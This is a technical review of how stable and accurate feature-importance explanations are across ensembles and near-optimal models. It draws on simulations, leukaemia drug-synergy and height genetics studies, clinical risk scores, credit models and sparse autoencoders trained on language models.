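Two trees can apply their tests in a different order and still make the same prediction for every input. RID counts them separately, so a function that many trees can express gets extra weight. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) corrects this by treating such trees as one. In a simulation where only one of three features mattered, the correction reduced each feature's average distance from its true importance. The distances fell from 0.120 to 0.092, from 0.136 to 0.105, and from 0.232 to 0.182.

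Another extension allows for unmeasured features. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) raises the loss threshold to include models that would be correct if the missing features were known, and reports bounds on importance instead of an average. The analyst has to judge how much the missing features could matter.

They also calculate how much to raise the threshold to allow for a finite sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, the increase is $\sqrt{\ln(C/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $C$ is at least the number of models truly within the threshold. With a million models, 10,000 rows and 95% confidence, this raises the threshold by 2.9 percentage points of error, and any complexity penalty would require a further increase. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of 1% could therefore miss many models that belong in it.

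For linear models that use few features, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* uses a simpler average, the share of near-optimal models that include each feature. In a simulation with 1,000 features, two neighbouring features appeared in similar shares of the top 1,000 models, which suggests that they were nearly interchangeable.

### Why the error follows excess risk

Averaging scores removes random differences between models but not errors the scores share. Paillard and colleagues show that leave-one-feature-out importance has such an error, and that it comes from the models' excess risk.

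The true importance of feature $j$ is the difference between two losses, $R^*_{-j} - R^*$, where $R^*$ is the lowest expected loss with all the features and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest without feature $j$. A trained model's measured loss is the lowest possible loss, plus the model's excess risk, plus sampling noise from the test set. Subtracting the measured loss of the full model from that of the model without feature $j$ gives

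$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\psi_j$ is the true importance, $\hat\psi_j$ is the estimate, and $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ are the excess risks of the two trained models. The last term is the sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Suppose the lowest possible losses are 1.00 with the feature and 1.10 without it, so its true importance is 0.10. If the trained models have excess risks of 0.20 and 0.14, their losses are 1.20 and 1.24, and the estimated importance is only 0.04. Retraining both models with new seeds and averaging the importance estimates still gives about 0.04. If averaging the predictions instead halves both excess risks, the losses become 1.10 and 1.17, and the estimate rises to 0.07.

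Williamson and colleagues had assumed that excess risk shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which would make this error negligible in large samples. Paillard and colleagues argue that neural networks and random forests with many features usually learn more slowly than that.

To estimate the gain from averaging predictions, they divide excess risk under squared loss into squared bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in the average over all possible training runs, and variance measures how much predictions differ between runs. Averaging $B$ models whose predictions have correlation $\rho$ leaves the bias unchanged and multiplies the variance by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$. They conclude that the error in the importance score shrinks by the same factor:

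$$\hat\psi_{\text{prediction}} - \psi = \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)\left(\hat\psi_{\text{explanation}} - \psi\right) + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

With ten models, the factor is 0.55 if $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.91 if $\rho = 0.9$. Prediction averaging would therefore remove 45% of the error in one case and 9% in the other. Even an unlimited number of models would remove only 50% and 10%, so less similar models help more than extra ones. (The last line of the published proof has 1 in place of the first $\rho$. This must be a misprint, since the factor would then exceed 1.)

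### The proof's premise about bias

The formula holds only if the full model and the model without feature $j$ have the same squared bias. Let $c$ be the factor above, and write $b^2$ and $V$ for squared bias and variance. Apart from sampling noise, the errors are

$$\text{explanation averaging: } (b_{-j}^2 - b^2) + (V_{-j} - V),$$
$$\text{prediction averaging: } (b_{-j}^2 - b^2) + c\,(V_{-j} - V).$$

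The factor $c$ applies to the whole error only when $b_{-j}^2 = b^2$. Paillard and colleagues correctly argue that an ensemble has the same bias as its members, but this doesn't make the bias terms cancel. The formula also assumes that removing the feature doesn't change $\rho$.

The premise can fail, for example, when we fit linear regressions to data from $y = x_1 + x_2^2 + \text{noise}$, with independent standard normal features. The true importance of $x_2$ is 2, the variance of $x_2^2$. But a straight line can't capture any of this effect, so the regression predicts equally well without $x_2$ and the estimated importance is about zero. Averaging a thousand such regressions still leaves an error of about −2 in the estimated importance.

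Paillard and colleagues assume that the model eventually learns the true function, which rules out this extreme case, but a neural network with strong regularisation or few training rows can have a similar bias. Prediction averaging can even do worse than explanation averaging if the errors offset each other. With a bias difference of 0.04 and a variance difference of −0.04, explanation averaging has no error on average, while prediction averaging with $c = 0.55$ is off by 0.018.

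The formula is therefore most reliable for models with low bias and high variance. Deep decision trees and large neural networks are often like this, and most of the experiments used them.

### Three synthetic benchmarks

Paillard and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on three standard test functions. Each data set had as much noise as signal and 20 features, most of which had little or no influence on the outcome.

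- Friedman 1 has five relevant features, all independent: $10\sin(\pi x_0x_1) + 20(x_2-0.5)^2 + 10x_3 + 5x_4$.
- Ishigami has three relevant features: $\sin x_0 + 7\sin^2 x_1 + 0.1x_2^4\sin x_0$. The features have a correlation of 0.3.
- The G-function multiplies together one term per feature, so every feature interacts with the others. Six features have a noticeable effect, and the correlation is again 0.3.

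The main comparison used neural networks, 512 rows and 100 random seeds. The researchers treated the importance estimated from 100,000 rows as the truth. On all three functions, averaging predictions gave more accurate leave-one-feature-out scores than averaging explanations and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. It also gave more stable rankings across cross-validation folds.

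The advantage of averaging predictions was larger when the models were trained on different bootstrap samples than when only their seeds differed. With different seeds alone, it was larger for neural networks than for random forests. Averaging predictions also gave more accurate scores in a simulation with 100 features, 25 of them relevant, and with TabICL, a large pretrained model for tabular data. With TabICL, both kinds of averaging identified the relevant features almost perfectly, so the better scores had little practical effect.

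On Friedman 1, the researchers divided the error in the importance scores into bias and variance. Explanation averaging sometimes had lower variance, but its bias was large enough to make its total error higher. This fits the theory. Random errors in a model's predictions can be positive or negative, but they always increase its squared loss, so they don't cancel when the analyst averages scores based on that loss.

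The results were similar for SAGE, which applies the Shapley rule to reductions in loss instead of to predictions. None of the three functions has features as strongly correlated as those in the two-feature example, where even a perfect leave-one-feature-out score for $x_1$ would be only 0.02.

### Cancer genes and blood proteins

The breast cancer experiment used real gene measurements from 572 patients with one of four cancer subtypes. Ten of the 50 genes were known drivers of the differences between subtypes. Paillard and colleagues shuffled the measurements of the other 40 across patients to remove any link with the subtypes. They trained ensembles of ten neural networks and ensembles of ten logistic regressions. With both, prediction averaging ranked the driver genes higher than explanation averaging did, especially near the top of the list.

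This is evidence that prediction averaging is correct on data with realistic driver genes. But shuffling also breaks the correlations between the 40 other genes and the drivers. In an ordinary cancer data set, an irrelevant gene can be strongly correlated with a driver, which makes the task harder.

They then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They kept 50 of the 2,922 proteins, choosing those with the strongest individual linear associations with body mass index. The ensemble combined ten boosted-tree models with different settings, each trained on a bootstrap sample. It explained 62% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.62$), while the single models explained 54% on average.

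Both kinds of averaging highlighted leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, and other proteins with known links to obesity. Prediction averaging also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin and fat mass, but with explanation averaging their error bars largely overlapped zero. The known biology makes the ensemble's result plausible, but nobody knows the true importance of each protein.

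The large difference in $R^2$ also suggests that some of the ten models were poor. Their learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1, and a rate of 1 often makes boosted trees overfit. The experiment compares two ways of using the same ten models, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble would improve on the model with the best validation score. But averaging predictions takes almost no extra computation for an analyst who has already trained these models with and without each feature.

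### Why conditional and permutation importance gain little

Conditional importance replaces a feature's value with a random draw from its distribution given the other features and measures how much the loss rises. Unlike leave-one-feature-out importance, it uses the same trained model before and after the replacement, so most of the model's excess risk cancels.

Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $e(x) = f(x) - f^*(x)$ the model's error, and $\tilde X$ a row with the replaced value. With squared loss, the importance of the feature is

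$$\mathbb{E}[(f^*(X)-f^*(\tilde X))^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*(X)-f^*(\tilde X))\,e(\tilde X)] + \mathbb{E}[e(\tilde X)^2] - \mathbb{E}[e(X)^2].$$

The altered rows have the same distribution as the originals, so the last two terms cancel. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is proportional to the model's error. Averaging the errors before or after computing the score therefore gives the same result. In the two-feature example, both kinds of averaging give $x_1$ a conditional importance of 0.02.

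For permutation importance, the last two terms cancel exactly only if the feature is independent of the others. Otherwise, shuffling creates unusual rows, and the model may make larger errors on them. That is why the two averages in the opening table differ by a factor of two.

In experiments by Paillard and colleagues, averaging predictions clearly improved the predictions but barely improved the permutation scores. No correlation between features exceeded 0.3, so the two kinds of averaging may differ more on data with closely related features.

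### Choosing members by their explanations

The factor $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$ favours members whose predictions differ. Zuin and Veloso look for members with different explanations as well:

1. Train many decision trees, each on a random subset of the features.
2. Keep the trees that predict about as well as a reference model.
3. Compute a vector of SHAP values for each tree, and group trees with similar vectors into clusters.
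4. Take the most central tree from each cluster.
5. Add features to each chosen tree while this improves the ensemble, provided the tree's explanation still belongs to its cluster.
6. Combine the trees' predictions.

The search needs many trees to find useful combinations of features. With 100 features and at most ten per tree, about 60,000 random subsets are needed for a 95% chance that at least one contains a given set of four features.

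Zuin and Veloso mainly tested prediction. They sampled 100,000 trees for each of nine public data sets and compared their ensemble with eight other methods. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Data set | Near-optimal share of trees | Their ensemble | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck failures | 12.4% | 0.911 | 0.888 |
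| Heart disease | 50.3% | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Wine quality | 8.9% | 0.805 | 0.804 |
| Nursery | 83.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Breast tumours | 21.5% | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Diabetes | 17.4% | 0.618 | 0.619 |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 19.4% | 0.848 | 0.897 |
| MADELON | below 0.5% | 0.746 | 0.852 |
| Speed dating | below 0.5% | 0.632 | 0.801 |

In the table, the ensemble had a clear lead only on truck failures. It did much worse on the two data sets with few near-optimal trees, because the clusters didn't offer enough different solutions. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the method consistently outperforms others when the Rashomon set is large enough.

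They checked stability once, on the gamma-ray data, by running the full procedure 30 times with new seeds. The ensembles had similar predictions and SHAP values each time, while ensembles of trees drawn at random from the whole near-optimal set varied more. This shows that choosing one tree per cluster makes the result more repeatable, but it can't show whether the SHAP values identify the right features.

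Separate explanations can also help experts reject bad models from an ensemble. At a steel company, metallurgists discarded models that recommended unrealistic amounts of carbon, and the company turned the most relevant remaining patterns into production rules. The rate of one type of surface defect fell from 49% to 3%. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the ensemble.

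Clustering also prevents the most common kind of model from dominating an average. In one near-optimal set in *CASHomon Sets*, 178 models were boosted trees, 66 were neural networks and 33 were single decision trees, and importance varied between these types. A plain average of their importance scores would mostly reflect boosted trees because the search kept more of them.

### Resampling or near-optimal trees

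Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, compared subbagging with ensembles of near-optimal trees from the SORTeD algorithm by Arslan and colleagues. Subbagging trains each model on a random subset of the rows, here half of them. Both methods combine predictions, and the study measured the stability of predicted labels, not of explanations.

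Many near-optimal trees made identical predictions. On the HELOC home loan data, 5,497 trees gave only 347 different sets of predictions for the test cases. The researchers removed the duplicates, grouped similar trees into 50 clusters, and gave each cluster one vote. They then retrained on altered data and recorded how often the predicted label changed.

| Average share of labels that changed | Single tree | Subbagging | Near-optimal trees |
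|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, 1,000 rows removed | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Synthetic data, 25 rows removed | 0.275 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| COMPAS, bootstrap samples | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The near-optimal trees matched subbagging on HELOC and did worse on the synthetic data, which the researchers had designed to have many competing models. On COMPAS, cases changed less often on average with near-optimal trees than with subbagging, but the least stable case changed more often (69% of the time against 57%). Edelhertz and colleagues conclude that near-optimal trees are not yet a general substitute for subbagging, which also works with almost any type of model.

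More disagreement among members didn't always make the ensemble more stable. On the synthetic data, using 500 clusters produced the highest average disagreement, but using ten gave more stable predictions. Low correlation between members helps when their errors cancel, but frequent disagreement doesn't guarantee that they will.

Subbagging also made some stable models less stable. The researchers removed one training row at a time from data on causes of death. Subbagging reduced the average share of changed labels from 15.5% to 1.1% for a neural network, but raised it from almost zero to 1.2% for naive Bayes, a simple probability model that was already very stable. Each new ensemble uses a new random draw of half-samples, which can change the label of a borderline case even when the training data stay the same.

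An analyst studying explanations should not remove duplicates in the same way, because models with identical predictions can rely on different features. Keeping only one of them would hide the other possible explanations.

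## Applied studies in cancer, genetics and credit

In applied work, researchers usually know only partly which features matter. They can still check an explanation against established knowledge, a separate data set or features they planted in the data. Studies of leukaemia, height, hospital patients and loans have used such checks, with varying success.

### Planted features in gene expression data

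Two drugs are synergistic when they work better together than their separate effects would suggest. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, Janizek (2022) looked for genes whose activity, or expression, predicts synergy in acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. This part of the thesis also appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023. Many genes are active together, so models that rely on different genes can predict about equally well.

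Before studying the drugs, Janizek built 240 data sets in which the features that determined the outcome were known. Each had 100 features of one of three kinds: independent random numbers, random numbers that included groups of five with a correlation of 0.99, or real gene expression from 223 patients. The artificial outcome depended on some of these features through one of four formulas, ranging from a weighted sum to a count of how many conditions were met, such as "this feature is above zero and that one is below it".

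An explanation scored 1 if it ranked all the true features at the top and 0 if it did no better than a random order. With ten true features, a score of 0.5 means their average rank is 28 out of 100. On real gene expression data, all the methods tended to score poorly, and their scores varied a lot between data sets. Correlation may not be the only reason, because these data sets were also smaller, with 223 rows instead of 1,000.

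Janizek then tested whether more accurate models have better explanations. For two data sets with groups of correlated features, Janizek trained 20 models of each of three types on bootstrap samples. The table gives the correlation between a model's test error and its explanation score. A negative correlation means more accurate models had better explanations.

| Models | Conditions formula | Multiplication formula |
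|---|---|---|
| 20 elastic nets | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| 20 neural networks | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| 20 XGBoost models | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| All 60 | −0.77 | −0.82 |

Accuracy was a good guide to which type of model to use, but not to which model of that type to explain. With only 20 models, a single correlation is imprecise, so the −0.22 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.60 to 0.25. But the six correlations within types average about −0.03, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

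Janizek next averaged the predictions of 20 models trained on bootstrap samples and explained the combined model. On average, explanations of the ensembles identified the true features better than explanations of single models did, and their scores varied less. This held for all three types of model and for several attribution methods. Ensembles also improved explanations more than two common forms of regularisation did.

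Part of this gain could come from better predictions, since ensembles usually predict better than their members. To check, Janizek sorted models into three bands by test error, and the ensembles had better explanations within each band. The bands are broad, so the ensembles may still have been somewhat more accurate than the single models in the same band.

The ensembles' importance scores were also more stable. For XGBoost on one data set, the average similarity between two sets of scores rose from 0.77 for single models to 0.98 for ensembles, on a scale where 1 means the same relative scores. The simple formula for averaging independent runs gives 0.985 for 20 models, so averaging out random differences is enough to explain the gain in stability. The results on planted features show that the scores also became more correct.

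### A gene signature for drug synergy

The real data contain 12,362 measurements of how tumour cells from 285 patients responded to about 130 pairs of drugs in the laboratory. Janizek measured synergy with the combination index,

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{d_1^{\text{pair}}}{d_1^{\text{alone}}} + \frac{d_2^{\text{pair}}}{d_2^{\text{alone}}},$$

where each $d$ is the dose needed to halve the cells' viability. If each drug needs only a quarter of its usual dose when the two are combined, the index is 0.5. Any value below 1 indicates synergy.

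XGBoost predicted better than the alternatives in 53 of 60 comparisons, so Janizek trained 100 XGBoost models with different seeds. Averaging their SHAP values amounts to explaining their average prediction. Janizek added models to the ensemble until its list of the top 100 genes stabilized. However, Janizek tested stability by comparing each list with the final one, and any growing ensemble must approach its own final list.

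Several of the top genes have known roles in differentiation, the process by which blood stem cells develop into mature cells. For example, higher expression of MEIS1, which helps drive leukaemia, was associated with higher predicted synergy. Genes that control differentiation were also more common near the top of the ranking than expected by chance (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple tests).

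This agreement with earlier biology is encouraging, but it is a weak test because researchers have linked so many genes to leukaemia that even a partly wrong list could look plausible.

Janizek therefore tested the differentiation pattern without using the model. Janizek took 12 lists of genes that are more active in either stem cells or mature cells and correlated their average expression with the measured synergy of each drug pair. Some pairs worked better together in tumours that resembled stem cells, and others, including many with the leukaemia drug venetoclax, in tumours that resembled mature cells. Errors in the SHAP values can't have produced these correlations, but the test used the same patients, so it doesn't replicate the result.

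Earlier laboratory work supports part of the pattern. Janizek's analysis linked venetoclax with ruxolitinib, among other pairs, to more mature tumours. Leukaemia cells that resemble monocytes, a type of mature blood cell, tend to resist venetoclax, and other researchers had shown that adding ruxolitinib can overcome this resistance.

The closest analysis to a replication used leukaemia cell lines from DepMap, a public database of experiments that disable one gene at a time. Differentiation signatures were associated with how much the cells depended on the genes that the drugs target. The association was stronger than expected by chance under three definitions of chance (p = 0.001, 0.001 and 0.026). This is independent evidence that differentiation matters for these drug targets, but it doesn't test whether two drugs work better together.

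The ensemble also recovered a known mechanism. Venetoclax blocks the protein BCL-2, and expression of the BCL2 gene was among the features that mattered for predictions about the drug. The model's inputs listed each drug's targets, but nothing in them linked a target to the column for that gene's expression. However, the effect was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.156 between the gene's expression and its venetoclax-specific score.

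The evidence for the differentiation signature is fairly good, but Janizek reports the biological analysis only for the ensemble, so it is unclear whether the ensemble was necessary to find the signature. A single XGBoost model might have led to the same pathway through a different list of genes.

### Planted variants in height data

Reynolds and Pan planted 400 artificial genetic variants among more than half a million real ones. A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. Some of the planted variants were additive, meaning each copy changes height by about the same amount. Others were dominant, where one copy has the full effect, or recessive, where two copies are needed. The rest came in interacting pairs, in which neither variant had a noticeable effect on its own. All the effects were small, with correlations to height between 0.018 and 0.070.

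The table gives recall, the share of planted variants that ranked in the top 1% of all variants. The first three rows are for explanations of the same neural network. The last row is for a standard genetic association test, which fits a separate linear regression for each variant.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
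| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For dominant variants, switching from integrated gradients to plain gradients raised recall from 0.39 to 0.99 without any change to the network. The network detected some recessive and interacting variants that the linear test missed, although it still missed most variants of these two kinds.

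To measure stability, Reynolds and Pan trained ten more networks, changing the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across the networks by the mean of those scores. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the attribution method.

They used the ten networks only to measure variability and did not test whether combining them finds more variants. Recall came from one network and precision from another. If the runs are independent, averaging ten scores would reduce the ratio to between 0.12 and 0.14, but it would not recover a variant that every network misses.

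SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy inputs, made the explanations from integrated gradients more correct but not much more stable. Overall recall rose from 0.40 to 0.61, while variability between networks fell only from 0.46 to 0.43.

To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained a network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, which they made by shuffling variants across people. As with knockoffs, the number of decoys in the top group estimates the number of false features there, so

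$$\text{precision} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top group}}{\text{real variants in the top group}}.$$

Among the top 1% of variants, precision ranged from 0.77 for integrated gradients to 0.92 for plain gradients. But nearby variants on a chromosome are often correlated, so a real variant can outrank the decoys just because it is near a causal one. It still counts as a success here, so a precision of 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of the top variants affect height.

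The recall test avoids the same difficulty, because the planted variants have no close neighbours that could stand in for them. Both measures are therefore likely to give better results than a test of whether the network can pick out the causal variant from a correlated group.

### Pooling importance over clinical models

Planted features are rare in clinical studies, where researchers more often compare the best model with many others. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, introduced a method for this called ShapleyVIC:

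1. Fit the best logistic regression.
2. Draw random coefficients around the best ones, and keep each draw whose loss is at most 5% above the minimum.
3. Compute SAGE scores, which are based on loss, for about 350 of these models.
4. Average the scores, giving more weight to more precise ones, and compute the range in which the score of another near-optimal model should fall 95% of the time.
5. Treat a feature as important only if this whole range is above zero.

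This is explanation averaging, and the range shows how much near-optimal models differ.

The first example uses six yes-or-no features to predict whether 7,214 people would reoffend within two years. In the best model, race had the second-highest average absolute SHAP value. Across 350 near-optimal models, race's average SAGE score was slightly below zero, and the range included zero. Being 20 or younger was the least important feature in the best model but was clearly important across the 350 models.

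Ning and colleagues conclude that race is less important than it appeared from the best model, as Dong and Rudin had found earlier using permutation importance on the same data. But the comparison changes the importance measure as well as the number of models. Average absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves predictions, whether or not this makes them more accurate. Race can move many predictions because it divides these people almost in half, whereas only 3% of them were 20 or younger.

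The difference seems to come largely from the importance measure. Among the 350 models, those with lower losses tended to have negative SAGE scores for race, so race might also have had little importance in the best model if the researchers had assessed that model with SAGE.

The tolerance is also wide for a data set of this size. If the lowest logistic loss is about 0.6 per row, a 5% tolerance over roughly 6,400 training rows allows the log-likelihood to fall about 190 units below the maximum. A 95% confidence region for seven coefficients allows a drop of only about 7. Many of the 350 models could therefore be detectably worse than the best one. The result shows that a model can predict acceptably without using race, but not that race has no association with reoffending once the other features are known.

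In *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) ranked 41 features by how well they predict death or readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. They checked the ranking by building simple risk scores from the top features and measuring how well those scores predicted the outcome. The table gives each score's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it.

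| Ranking method | Features used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6 | 0.739 |
| Random forest | 16 | 0.759 |
| ShapleyVIC | 6 | 0.756 |

Six features chosen with ShapleyVIC did almost as well as 16 chosen with the random forest. Much of the difference probably comes from metastatic cancer, which had the second-highest average ShapleyVIC value but ranked 16th in the random forest. The forest's top 15 features were all numeric, whereas metastatic cancer is a yes-or-no feature. A common importance measure for random forests favours features with many possible cut-offs, which could explain this order.

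The random forest is already an ensemble, so this experiment doesn't compare one model with many. The risk scores are based on logistic regression, and a ranking from the single best logistic regression might have worked just as well. The study shows that the new ranking is useful, but not that it is useful because it pools 350 models.

A later clinical study, *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* (2024), reports that ShapleyVIC identified important features that a random forest and XGBoost had missed. The findings largely held in subsamples of 2,500 and 500 patients, which is evidence that they are stable. The claim that the features are important still depends on whether they make clinical sense.

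### Credit models that mostly agree

Near-optimal models don't always disagree much. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, predicted defaults from 32,581 loan applications, using a neural network and four boosted-tree models with different settings. On average, two models shared 8.6 of their ten most important features, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.78. All five models ranked loan grade and loan size relative to income in the top three.

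Two random lists of ten drawn from the 17 features would share 5.9 on average, so much of the overlap could be due to chance. The rank correlation is better evidence that the models agreed.

Switching the explanation method made more difference. Pratama and Tseng combined the five models into one and explained it with SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, and only one feature was in both top threes. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked 11th with SHAP.

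Some of this disagreement arises because the LIME scores were coefficients, while SHAP values also depend on how far each applicant's value is from the norm. A rare trait can therefore have a large coefficient but a small average SHAP value. The researchers also used 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. Averaging more models would not remove these differences.

This agreement between models may not contradict Ley and colleagues, who found that their credit networks' explanations of individual applicants often changed with the seed. Pratama and Tseng compared importance over many applicants, didn't retrain their models with new seeds, and used boosted trees for four of their five models.

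Pratama and Tseng checked only whether the models agreed. A logistic regression relied heavily on the interest rate and past defaults, but these ranked 12th and 16th in the combined model. The logistic regression predicted much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.866 against 0.954, so choosing by validation loss would rule it out. However, Pratama and Tseng argue that the loan grade already reflects both the interest rate and past defaults. If so, an applicant who is told only about the grade won't learn that an earlier default lowered it.

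### When one model was good enough

A single model was enough when the effects were simple and the true features had no close substitutes. In Janizek's simulations, every method, even ranking features by their correlation with the outcome, put all the true features first when the features were independent and the outcome was a weighted sum. With one network, every attribution method also found all the additive variants that Reynolds and Pan planted.

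One model can also be enough to identify the main features across a whole data set. Ning and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements, using a random sample of 20,000 patients. Six of the seven most important features in the best model were also in the top seven across 350 near-optimal models, though the lower ranks changed more. The pooled ranking is uncertain because the researchers took the absolute values of the SAGE scores for the 11 most correlated features, which can make random noise look like importance.

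A single model was less reliable for judging the importance of creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Creatinine ranked 14th in the best intensive-care model and 13th in the pooled ranking, which suggests only moderate importance, but it was among the top seven features in 19 of the 350 models. A hospital deciding whether it can do without the test would need to know that some good models rely on it heavily.

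Even when models agree about the main features, a decision about one person is harder to explain. In the combined credit model, income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, so an applicant can't tell from an overall ranking whether their income helped or hurt. This split could reflect a real interaction, since the effect of income may depend on the size of the loan. When Pratama and Tseng had a small language model turn one applicant's scores into a written explanation, it reversed the direction of three factors.

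## Explaining language models with sparse autoencoders

Because a language model has no short list of named inputs to rank, researchers who want to explain one often train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its internal activations and treat what the autoencoder learns as the explanation. They usually keep a single autoencoder because of its low loss, so they face the same selection problem as an analyst who keeps the model with the best validation loss. But retrained credit networks may work differently from one another, whereas the language model is the same each time an autoencoder is trained. Any disagreement between autoencoders therefore comes from the explanation rather than from the language model.

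### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, the activation $a$. One number in this vector often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE approximates the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i c_i f_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

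The encoder computes the coefficients $c_i$, most of which are zero, and the decoder adds up the directions $f_i$, each multiplied by its coefficient. Researchers call these directions features, although the autoencoder learns them and they are not input variables. One feature might respond to percent signs and another to adverbs such as "often". To label a feature, researchers look at the text on which its coefficient is large, or have another language model do this.

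The basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that favours using few features at a time. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token.

Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term measures whether the features mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An infinitely large dictionary could store a separate direction for each activation and so reconstruct every activation perfectly, with one active feature per token, without explaining anything.

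### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features, and they were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with only the random seed differing between them.

The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is far above chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. But it is a loose definition of "the same feature", since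 it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. The bigger dictionary may explain part of that drop, because larger dictionaries also overlapped less on Pythia. Allowing more active features per token also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

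With nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run. If every feature had a 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore reappear much more reliably than others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this feature by feature with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, perhaps because the dictionaries were half the size and the test compared only decoder directions. They also compared several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. In the table, a stable feature reappears in at least 95% of runs and an unstable one in at most 5%.

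| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The last TopK and JumpReLU models reconstruct the activations equally well, but the TopK model has three times as many unstable features. An analyst who wants about 60 active features and chooses by reconstruction quality would pick TopK, the least stable of the three types.

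More training didn't remove the problem. The unstable share of TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

An analyst can estimate which features are stable without retraining. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did this with six statistics from a single run. The statistics ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

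### Missing features and conflicting features

A feature found in one SAE may simply be missing from another. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. The second SAE lacks the citation feature, but nothing in it contradicts the first, and an analyst could combine the features from both.

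Two runs conflict when they divide the same region of activation space differently. Suppose the language model stores some information as a position in a plane. One SAE might describe it with the directions north, south, east and west, and another with north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Both can reconstruct every position exactly, with at most two active features. A researcher using the first SAE might conclude that "north" is one of the model's basic units, but the second SAE gives equal support to "north-east", and combining their lists of features doesn't settle which is right.

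The similarity between north and north-east is 0.71, so they would count as the same feature under the usual threshold. In practice, most matches are closer than this. Lim and colleagues found that matched features tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. However, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a 2026 study of vision models, recommends comparing directions and separately checking whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output.

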